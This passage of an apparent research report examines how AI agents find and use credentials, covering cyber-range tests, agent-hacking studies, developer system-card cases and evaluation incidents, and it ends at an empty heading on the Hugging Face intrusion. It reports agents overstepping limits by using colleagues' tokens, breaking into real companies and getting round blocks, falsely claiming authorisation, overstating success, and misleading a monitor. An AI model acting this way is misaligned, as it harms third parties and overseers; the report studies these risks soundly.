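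Although 41% of intrusions began with a credential, the share in which the intruder later found one could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 100%.

The same password can be a discovered credential in one intrusion and the means of entry in another. Malware that copies a saved password from a contractor's computer has discovered a credential there. If someone buys that password and uses it to get into the systems of the contractor's employer, the employer's investigators record a stolen credential as the way in. High figures for entry with stolen credentials therefore partly reflect how many credentials intruders find on other people's machines. But many stolen credentials also come from phishing and password guessing, and the entry figures don't separate these sources.

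### How quickly the intruder moves

Defenders may be able to stop an intruder from using a found credential to spread if they react between the foothold and the first lateral movement. CrowdStrike, another company that sells security services, popularised the term "breakout time" for this interval. An average breakout time includes only intruders who moved, so it leaves out those who found nothing or lost access first. It also combines every method of moving, so a short average doesn't prove that intruders are finding passwords quickly.

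CISA's 2024 team used its SSH keys to reach several Linux servers within a week of getting in, and compromised a domain controller after about two weeks. The team had about three months and was trying to stay hidden, so a less cautious intruder with the same keys could presumably have moved much faster.

Organisation B's number is more useful because it shows how much time an intruder has before a competent defender responds. An intruder who needed 15 minutes to find a password and log in elsewhere would have escaped from one of the three workstations before staff isolated it. One who needed five minutes would have escaped from two. Software that can read a home folder as soon as it arrives could easily work that fast, provided the folder contains a usable password.

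Intruders need to act quickly only if the defenders know about the intrusion. At Organisation B, the defenders were alerted when security software flagged a malicious file. At Organisation A and in the 2022 test, the intruder was under no time pressure. An agent that the owner had installed would often be under none either, since its arrival on the machine isn't suspicious and there may be no alert until it uses a credential in an unusual way.

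### The rate that nobody has measured

None of these sources gives the probability that a user with ordinary rights on an ordinary machine will find a credential that works elsewhere. This probability is close to *s*, the average number of working credentials per machine in the branching estimate, and the estimate is very sensitive to *s*.

Some reports give precise counts of the credentials found but not the totals needed to calculate a rate. One share yielded 61 private keys, but we don't know how many of them still worked, how many home folders contained none, or how many files the team searched to find them. CISA's 2023 advisory on the 2022 test comes closer because it reports that open file shares held nothing useful, although it doesn't give the number of shares the team examined. Heat-ray started from a random sample of machines, but it counted the logins that people left behind and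 ignored passwords in files.

To measure the rate, researchers would have to pick machines at random from several organisations, search each one under an ordinary user's account and, with the owner's permission, test every credential they found. They would also have to report the machines with no credentials as carefully as the others. Red teams are poorly placed to do this because they look for the most promising machine and stop searching once they have what they need.

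The result would also depend on who was reading the files. CISA's testers are experts who were looking for credentials and know which folders tend to contain keys. An agent fixing a bug opens fewer of those folders, but it may open the project's configuration files hundreds of times a day across thousands of companies. Agents could therefore find many credentials even if the rate per machine is low.

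## Experiments with AI agents told to attack test networks

Nobody knows how often ordinary machines hold usable credentials, but researchers can control this on a test network. They can plant a secret, run an AI agent and see whether it finds the secret and uses it to gain access. In the branching estimate, they set *s* and *k* themselves and learn something about *r*, the share of credentials that the reader notices. Researchers told the agent to attack in all of these experiments, so the results show only what agents can do.

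### A hardened network with no planted route

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Two OpenAI models have taken over its hardest range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the exception to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

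Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows domains for the corporate, management and research sides, and a dedicated workstation for administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no credentials for any of the domains. To succeed, they had to obtain one very powerful credential, the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator.

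Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate route from start to finish. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This shows remarkable hacking skill in general, and an agent this skilled may not need credentials that a careless employee left exposed. But it is weaker evidence about how agents use discovered credentials, because the range had no real users or clutter from years of use, and so probably held few of the forgotten scripts and text files that CISA's teams found useful.

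Some of the test conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a separate, protected part of memory, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. This omission is significant because the test ends with the theft of a password hash. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the externally facing machines. The 12 successes therefore came on a somewhat easier network than the one AISI designed.

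The medians for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and a cost of $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on these figures.

### How far models get in The Last Ones

For most models, the best record of progress comes from an older AISI range called The Last Ones. It has four subnets and about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses AISI's data, groups the steps into nine milestones. The agent starts without credentials and must steal some to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though this is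 not a timed result.

AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

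Mythos Preview's runs varied widely around the average of 22 steps. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the seven that failed. That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. The newer model's advantage seems to have come mostly from the runs in which it got past the middle of the chain and finished it.

A complete run shows that the agent stole credentials and used them to move through the network, because it had none at the start. A partial run is harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists credential theft alongside reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and reverse engineering, so a total such as 16 steps doesn't show whether the agent stopped because it overlooked a password or because it couldn't reverse-engineer a program. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier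 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds another possibility, that the agent has the skill for the next step but can't sustain a long plan.

The same analysis covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can cut off an intruder by banning an account. GLM-5.2, the strongest one tested, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for either Opus model. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

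The models were still improving when they reached AISI's token limit, so an agent that fails a test with a lower limit might have succeeded with more tokens. Several of the academic experiments below used far lower limits than AISI's.

### Steps attempted and steps completed

Agents often report success when they have failed, so a count of completed steps is only as reliable as the check on each one. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment in *Autonomous Adversary* to address this problem. Working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, they set up a Windows test network and broke each attack into a list of tasks, each with a specific sign of success. Stealing the administrator's credential counted only if the hash appeared in the output, and using it counted only if a program was running under the administrator's account.

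A second copy of the model judged from the output whether the agent had met each condition. This check distinguishes attempts from successes, but a copy of the same model may share the agent's blind spots. Mamun and colleagues checked every ruling by hand in only one of their three modes, where an expert supplied the plan. They acknowledge that the judge sometimes rejected real successes and sometimes accepted thin evidence.

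In the second mode, the model wrote its own plan. In the third, it also had to investigate the network from scratch. It began by drawing a map of machines, accounts and exposed credentials that closely resembles a credential graph. The table shows how many tasks the judge accepted.

| Model | Simpler attack, expert's plan | Simpler attack, own plan | Simpler attack, fully autonomous | Harder attack, expert's plan | Harder attack, fully autonomous |
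|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

These results are the best of several runs, so they show roughly how far each model could get, but not how often it would get that far. Only the expert's plans allow a fair comparison between models, because in the other columns each model wrote the list of tasks it was marked against, and a model that lists many easy tasks will score well.

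Even so, the table gives some idea of where the models failed. With the expert's plan for the simpler attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed three tasks, and the fourth was stealing the administrator's credential. In the harder attack, the third, fourth and fifth tasks were to find an archive file, recover its password, and try that password elsewhere. If the models did the tasks in order, all four recovered the password and all except Gemini reused it successfully. The two Claude models then failed to run a program with domain administrator rights.

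Whether a run counts as a success can depend on the scoring method. In one run, Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 tasks it had set itself. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, but it found another way in and read the protected file. The run would be a success if scored only on reaching the goal and a failure if scored only on the credential task. Someone who saw only the first score might assume that the agent had stolen the credential.

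### From noticing a secret to logging in with it

To turn a secret into access, an agent has to notice it, recognise what it opens, keep track of it until it is needed, and use it correctly. The most detailed evidence on where agents fail at this comes from *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, February 2025). The paper describes an assumed-breach test, in which the attacker starts inside the company's network. The target was a public training network of five Windows servers in three domains, with simulated users. OpenAI's o1 made the plans, and GPT-4o turned them into commands.

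Each of the six two-hour runs compromised at least one account, and together they made 11 compromises across five different accounts. A run cost $23.16 on average. Happe and Cito report a cost of $17.47 per compromised account, which is the average of the six runs' separate figures. Dividing the total cost by the 11 compromises gives about $12.63. Firms that sell penetration tests typically charge between $100 and $300 an hour, but no human tester attacked the same network, so the savings are less certain than the costs.

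Noticing useful files was the easy part of the task. The shared folders held three, and the planner picked out all of them. One was a script containing a plain-text password, which the agent spotted every time it examined the script. This fits the earlier expectation that a plain-text password in a file is the most useful kind of credential for an agent that mainly reads text. But three files are a tiny sample, and the agent didn't have to find them among thousands of irrelevant ones.

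The agent did much worse with a secret that needed interpretation. The second file was a note from one employee to another that mentioned a word that was probably a password. The agent picked out the two names but did not connect them with the network's user accounts, and it never added the word to its list of passwords to try. The third file held an encrypted password, which the agent identified but spent a long time trying to decrypt without success. Both models date from 2024, and today's models would probably handle the note better.

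The agent lost track of information partly because of how the researchers had built it. GPT-4o's record of its work disappeared after each task, so o1 had to pass on anything the next task required. In one typical failure, o1 told GPT-4o to crack a user's password hash but left out the hash. GPT-4o then searched its own machine for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash again. These attempts cost money even when they worked, and the task ended if they failed. Mamun and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in newer models, which repeated finished steps because they had lost track of the earlier results. Keeping a written list of findings would probably prevent most of these failures. The intruder in the Mexican campaign did something similar when he fed structured reports on the servers into new Claude sessions.

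Using credentials was the least reliable stage. GPT-4o issued invalid commands 35.9% of the time. It failed in 94% of its attempts to run one password-cracking program, mostly because it supplied hashes in the wrong format, but it often succeeded by switching to another program. It never logged in with a stolen hash directly. It recovered from many errors by reading the error messages, but some tools report a wrong password as a network fault, so it couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

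Newer models still had trouble with command syntax and often needed several attempts. They also sometimes acted as though they had credentials that they didn't have. In one run reported by Mamun and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes failing to collect an administrator's credentials. The judge marked the task as incomplete, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded and tried an old administrator password on a new machine. The password didn't work, and the run ended short of its goal. Opus 4.5 made similar assumptions in other runs. Claude had shown similar overconfidence about credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign.

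Such mistakes do little harm on a test network, where the agent can try again. On a monitored network, defenders commonly watch for bursts of failed logins by privileged accounts. A model that is often wrong about which passwords it has may therefore do worse on a real network than its test scores suggest. However, all the models in both studies are at least a year old. AISI's latest results don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra makes this mistake, but it evidently doesn't make it often enough to fail.

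Found passwords were also a fairly small part of what the 2025 agent did. When testers sorted its tasks into ATT&CK techniques, they put 62 under guessing and cracking passwords and only six under unsecured credentials, all from three of the six runs. The agent could read a password out of a script, but it spent most of its time trying to get passwords in other ways.

### Letting other software type the commands

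If agents fail because they get commands wrong, software could write the commands for them. Singer, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025) by putting a layer of software between the model and the network. The model specifies an action, such as taking over a particular machine or searching it, and the layer turns that into working commands. The layer also records what the attacker has learned so far, so the model doesn't have to keep track of every credential.

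Large models that wrote their own commands did not fully succeed on any of the ten simulated networks. When the layer wrote the commands for them, models carried out attacks on nine. This suggests that, even in early 2025, models were better at choosing the next target than at writing the commands to reach it. A model could pick the right machine and the right password and still fail because it misplaced an option in a command.

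Mamun and colleagues object that such a layer hides failures that would stop an agent working alone, such as failing to recover from errors. That criticism is fair if the question is what a model can do unaided. But an intruder wouldn't care whether the model or the layer issues the commands, and could write or download the layer once and use it with any model. The layer also handles much of the remembering and using described above, so a test without one may be a poor guide to what an agent with one can do.

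The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had the same difficulty. It tested nine American and nine Chinese models on a defended Windows network without supporting software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Only Claude Mythos achieved the final goal, full control of the domain. But Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, which depends on the model together with its software and tools. A later addendum replaced some of the rankings. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to the US government and urges it to spend more, so its broader warnings deserve some caution, but this conclusion agrees with that of Singer and colleagues.

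By 2026 the strongest models seem to need less help. AISI's original tests on the range The Last Ones used a standard agent loop, in which the model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed the range by issuing commands themselves.

### Planted secrets and missing defenders

Success in these experiments can't show how often an agent would find a usable credential on a real network, because the builders put the secrets there to be found. A route through The Last Ones is certain to exist, since the test requires one. An agent in a real company might search a hundred machines and find nothing that works.

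A password planted in a script is a reasonable stand-in for a forgotten one, because CISA's teams found credentials in real organisations in much the same places that test builders plant them. But test networks lack the clutter of real ones, such as thousands of irrelevant files, passwords that expired years ago, and accounts whose owners have left. Clutter makes secrets harder to notice, but it also leaves more of them to find. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger for an agent.

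Training data could also inflate the results. Happe and Cito used a network whose design and passwords are on the internet, so a model could have learned them in training. They searched their logs for moves that made sense only if the agent already knew an answer, such as trying a correct password before finding it, and saw none. Many walkthroughs of the network have been published, and later models may have seen more of them in training.

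The absence of defenders is a more serious weakness. The Last Ones has no defensive tools, and agents aren't penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy added automated protection on each machine but had nobody, human or AI, to respond to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours there. At Organisation B, the better defended of the two organisations that CISA attacked simultaneously, staff isolated the infected workstations within 20 minutes. An intruder who needed 15 hours on a network like that would have to avoid detection throughout.

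*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacking agents against AI defenders that had administrator access to the monitoring systems. Of the three models that played the attacker, only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an intrusion over many steps. It was also the best of the three on ordinary hacking tests, so defenders may raise the skill an attacker needs without changing which models do best.

Another way to address the complaint about realism is to use a real network. In a Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professional testers and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid weaknesses, and 82% of its submissions were valid. One version cost about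 $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, which is further evidence that the supporting software matters.

The ARTEMIS test addresses part of the complaint, because the agent found real weaknesses at a professional rate on a network that nobody had arranged for it. But the score counted weaknesses found and reported, so it doesn't show how often the agent took a credential from one machine and used it on the next. The agent also raised more false alarms than the human participants did. In at least one case, it reported that a default password had worked when the site had sent it back to the login page. Mamun and colleagues later saw the same confusion between trying a credential and having one. The university had also agreed to the test, so its defenders weren't trying to remove the agents from the network.

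Evidence from live networks attacked without their owners' consent is less systematic but harder to dismiss. Agents helped intruders find and use credentials in both the GTG-1002 and the Mexican campaigns. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, no person was directing the agent. An agent told to attack can clearly find credentials on real networks and use them to move through those networks. The strongest models can now do this without human help on a poorly defended network, and the open-weight models that AISI tested in the summer of 2026 were four to seven months behind them.

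It is still unclear how likely these agents are to succeed against an alert defender. A single careful login with a found password might go unnoticed, but the hours of trial and error these agents still need would give a competent security team many chances to catch them. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges, which should show how much of the agents' success depends on no one monitoring the network.

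## Developers' reports of AI agents using credentials they were not given

An AI agent that can steal a password when told to attack may still leave alone a password it finds while fixing a bug. The main evidence on this comes from developers' reports, especially system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's system cards are useful because its staff use Claude for engineering work and the company monitors what the agents do.

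### Borrowed tokens in everyday engineering

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two cases from pilot use inside the company. In one, a user asked the agent to make a GitHub pull request (a proposal to merge code changes into a shared project). The agent had no GitHub login. It could have asked the user to log in, but it searched an internal system, found a personal access token that somebody had misplaced there, and used it. According to Anthropic, the agent knew the token belonged to a different user.

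In the other case, the agent needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used it to message a bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel, from the user's account. The agent had deliberately broad permissions on that computer, so reading the token probably broke no access rule, but those permissions did not obviously cover posting messages in the user's name.

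Neither case required hacking skill. The agent could read the tokens, a copy was enough to log in, and the agent chose to use what it had found, so all three conditions for turning reading into access were met during ordinary office work. During internal testing, a second model reviewed about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code and found occasional further cases of what Anthropic calls aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

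Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, inspected the memory of running programs and took credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API, all of which Anthropic had intentionally kept from them. They occasionally kept trying to work around an obstacle after Claude Code or similar software had warned them not to.

This changes an earlier expectation about what an agent can read. An owner should not assume that a secret is out of an agent's reach just because it exists only in memory. MITRE says that taking passwords from memory on Linux requires root, but Linux often also lets a program inspect other programs running under the same account, and an agent usually shares its account with the user's other software. Anthropic doesn't say which rights the agent had in these cases.

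The agents don't seem to have used these credentials by accident. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during various kinds of unwanted actions and regularly found signs that it represented what it was doing as a rule violation or a security risk, even when its written reasoning didn't clearly show this.

### How rare is rare?

Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. One typical method was to search for missing Slack or GitHub credentials. The figure also includes other methods, such as starting a job with looser permissions, so the detected rate for credentials alone must be lower.

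The figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a completion is usually a single reply from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds of replies in a session. If every session had 200, a rate just under 0.01% would be compatible with an attempt in almost 2% of sessions. In most of those sessions, the agent would also never lack a credential it needed. Anthropic doesn't report how often an agent goes looking for a credential when it does lack one, a rate that would be more informative and could be far higher.

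Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions, and most, as far as Anthropic describes them, had nothing to do with credentials. Anthropic adjusted the training several times and considers the final model greatly improved, though not completely free of the tendency. Its tests had given little warning. A team examined the first usable version for 24 hours before staff could run it as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored daily use. Anthropic says its automated tests don't imitate long sessions on networked computers well, so a clean result is weak evidence about how an agent will behave over hours of work on a real machine.

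Automated tests sometimes catch the behaviour. In one simulated session, Claude Mythos 5 had to create a pull request, but the environment blocked GitHub's command-line program, citing security concerns. The model found another employee's GitHub token among the Kubernetes secrets. It described using the token as "ethically questionable", noted that the request would appear under that employee's name, and questioned whether it should proceed, but went ahead. Anthropic gives this as one example from about 2,900 test sessions and reports no separate rate for the use of credentials the model was not given. Scores for most kinds of unwanted initiative were very low.

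Later models still sometimes work around blocks. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally got round safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases too made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and they may not have involved credentials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this does not rule out those already known from earlier models.

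### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how often an agent uses unassigned credentials left within its reach during harmless tasks. Anthropic ran a similar test of Opus 4.6 on tasks that involve clicking through ordinary programs. It made each task impossible to do as intended but left open an obviously improper shortcut, such as a hidden programming interface or credentials that would get the agent past a login page. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5 did, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for the credentials.

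In the same test, Opus 4.6 used other workarounds more often than earlier models did, even when its instructions discouraged them. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. A model can therefore take flagrant shortcuts slightly less often and still use workarounds too readily overall.

A proper experiment would give agents the same harmless task with and without the access it needs, and put a working credential in a file they are likely to open. Some credentials should carry a colleague's name or a warning. The researchers would count how many agents read the credential, how many used it, and how many told the user about it.

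The comparison between blocked and unblocked tasks matters because each of the cases that Anthropic describes in detail began with an agent lacking access. That pattern could be partly an artefact of the monitoring, since software that looks for agents getting round restrictions will mostly find cases that involved a restriction. An agent that tests a query with the database password in a project's settings file may be doing exactly what the user wants. Nobody would report this as an incident, even if the password opened a live database that the user never meant the agent to touch.

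### Four exercises that spilled onto real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models had orders to attack but broke into systems that were not part of the exercise. The company started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had entered Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs.

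In August Anthropic found another incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

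Even a search that large could miss credential misuse. An agent that used a borrowed token on an internal server might show no sign of internet access, and using a colleague's GitHub token would probably be too mild to count. Claude can also be misled when it reviews an agent's actions. When Anthropic tested a different Claude-based monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

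All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular, in which the model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompt did not specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, and each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

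| Model | Credential and where it was | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Password in a file on an outside party's machine | Administrator access to that machine |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials found inside the exercise | The real internet |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials leaked by a security company's package scanner | The company's live database |
| Internal research model | Access tokens and passwords, some from an exposed debugging page | One outside organisation's systems |
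| Claude Opus 4.7 | Application and infrastructure credentials in a real company's systems | Anthropic does not say |

The Opus 4.6 incident looks most like the cases in which human intruders found passwords. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a network address conflict. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Eventually it explored further and got into a machine belonging to somebody outside the exercise. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to get into, and read one person's private information.

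Mythos 5 obtained its most valuable credential from a company it had not targeted. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional target would install the package. Registering an account took hundreds of actions. At one point the model tried and failed to buy a phone number using credentials for online payment services.

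PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials while checking the package, and Mythos 5 used them to access the company's database. Because the scanner was meant to run untrusted software, it was a poor place to keep working credentials for anything important.

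Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. Over four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it deleted a user's account. The exercise automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one organisation, but stopped after identifying it as real.

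### What made the models stop, and what did not

In July Anthropic found the research model's decision to back off somewhat encouraging, because the model was the newest of the three then known to be involved. Later experiments make the decision look more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts.

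The same model backed off every time the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the company was real. It seems to have been willing to spare real victims but slow to accept that it had found one. Separate copies of the model were shown individual pieces of evidence from the period when it was testing whether the internet was real. They judged that 66% of the pieces indicated a real system, while the model had read only 31% that way during the run.

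Mythos 5 was much less swayed by evidence that the systems were real. Separate copies judged 79% of what it had seen to come from real systems, but during the run it clearly said so after only about 1 in 100 actions. Stronger hints made it more likely to mention that the systems might be real but had no clear effect on what it did. Telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of attempts it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

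Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified the company as real, but when asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of attempts in which it accessed the company's systems from about 69% to about 23%, and in nearly all of that 23% it only read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

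This last result probably matters most for found credentials. An agent that borrows a colleague's token has no reason to doubt that GitHub is real, so the main issue is whether it checks that it has permission to use the token. Opus 4.7 raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the re-runs. It responded well when someone else raised them, but a password in a forgotten script rarely comes with a notice about who may use it.

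A rule at the start of a session may not be enough either. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it, immediately before a harmful step, which systems were in scope, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step.

Allowing the agent to stop worked better. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, and the model then ended the exercise every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had been trying to do the same thing. In ordinary work, the equivalent is an agent that can tell the user it lacks a login and wait for an answer, without treating the task as a failure.

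### The replications and what they count

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the permitted systems. A run counted against the model if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package, faking an identity or deceiving a person. In another, the model could not finish ordinary software or data work without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

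| Model | Severely harmful action in the attack exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The 82% for Mythos 5 and the figures of about 30% for the two newest models are rates of harmful action in one scenario, not rates of credential use. A run in which the model invented an identity to open an account counts fully, even if it never found a password. The figures also cannot be used to predict how often such actions happen in real work, because the model that ran the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the exercise had no legitimate solution.

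Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said, correctly, that they were in a simulation. If the staging was unconvincing, the percentages overstate how worrying their conduct is. However, Mythos 5 had said the same thing while on the real internet, so an agent's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor safeguard against real harm.

The models also rank differently in the two columns. On the attack exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improve greatly on Mythos 5 but do no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. In coding work, the newer models are clearly better. If a model's readiness to overstep its limits depends this much on the setting, neither column can safely replace measuring what the model does with an access token it happens to find.

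A more relevant test used a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, in which the model had to take administrator credentials and then use a leaked service token to finish. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The result is encouraging for the released models, but their prompt included a rule that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, and people rarely state the rules so clearly when they ask for a pull request.

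### Is ordinary use different?

Anthropic believes that behaviour like that in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Several facts support this view. The models had been instructed to break in, had no working way to finish as planned, and had many hours to keep trying. They also lacked the safeguards of released models. Anthropic tested the classifiers it uses to block cyberattacks on three of the incidents and found that they would have stopped all three.

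According to the system cards, Opus 4.6 took another employee's GitHub token although nobody had told it to attack anything, and Mythos Preview searched for credentials it had not been given while helping staff with their work. Anthropic does not regard the recklessness in the four incidents as a new kind of failure, and it cites Mythos Preview's searches as an earlier, milder example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should pay attention to what a capable model does when given a difficult goal and imperfectly enforced limits, as well as to what criminals might ask of it.

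Both readings can be right because they concern behaviour of different severity. A request to fix a bug does seem unlikely to lead an agent to spend a day attacking strangers, but such requests have led agents to use tokens they were not given, more than once, at a company that was watching for it. The evidence for this is strong because the cases are specific and Anthropic had little to gain from publishing them. But it comes from one developer's models, and that developer chose what to disclose. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

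The safeguards are also better suited to overt attacks than to the misuse of credentials during ordinary work. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers for cyberattacks reacted almost at once, probably because the instructions described an attack. An instruction to open a pull request doesn't, so the classifiers would probably do little to stop an agent from using a colleague's token to carry it out. The model that reviews individual actions in Claude Code's automatic mode is more relevant. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like a normal exercise.

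Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. Where an agent uses credentials it was not given, that judgement depends heavily on what those credentials give access to. Opus 4.6 used its tokens to submit some code and ask a question, so the damage was slight. Nothing in either account suggests that the agent checked what else the token would have let it do.

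## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents at Anthropic used their borrowed tokens for minor tasks. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used credentials they found to get deep into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They tested what each credential gave them access to, then looked there for the next one.

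OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a piece of software to capture a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on released models to measure the models' full abilities. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examine its records. On 8 July some of the agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet.

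### A token used to look for a file

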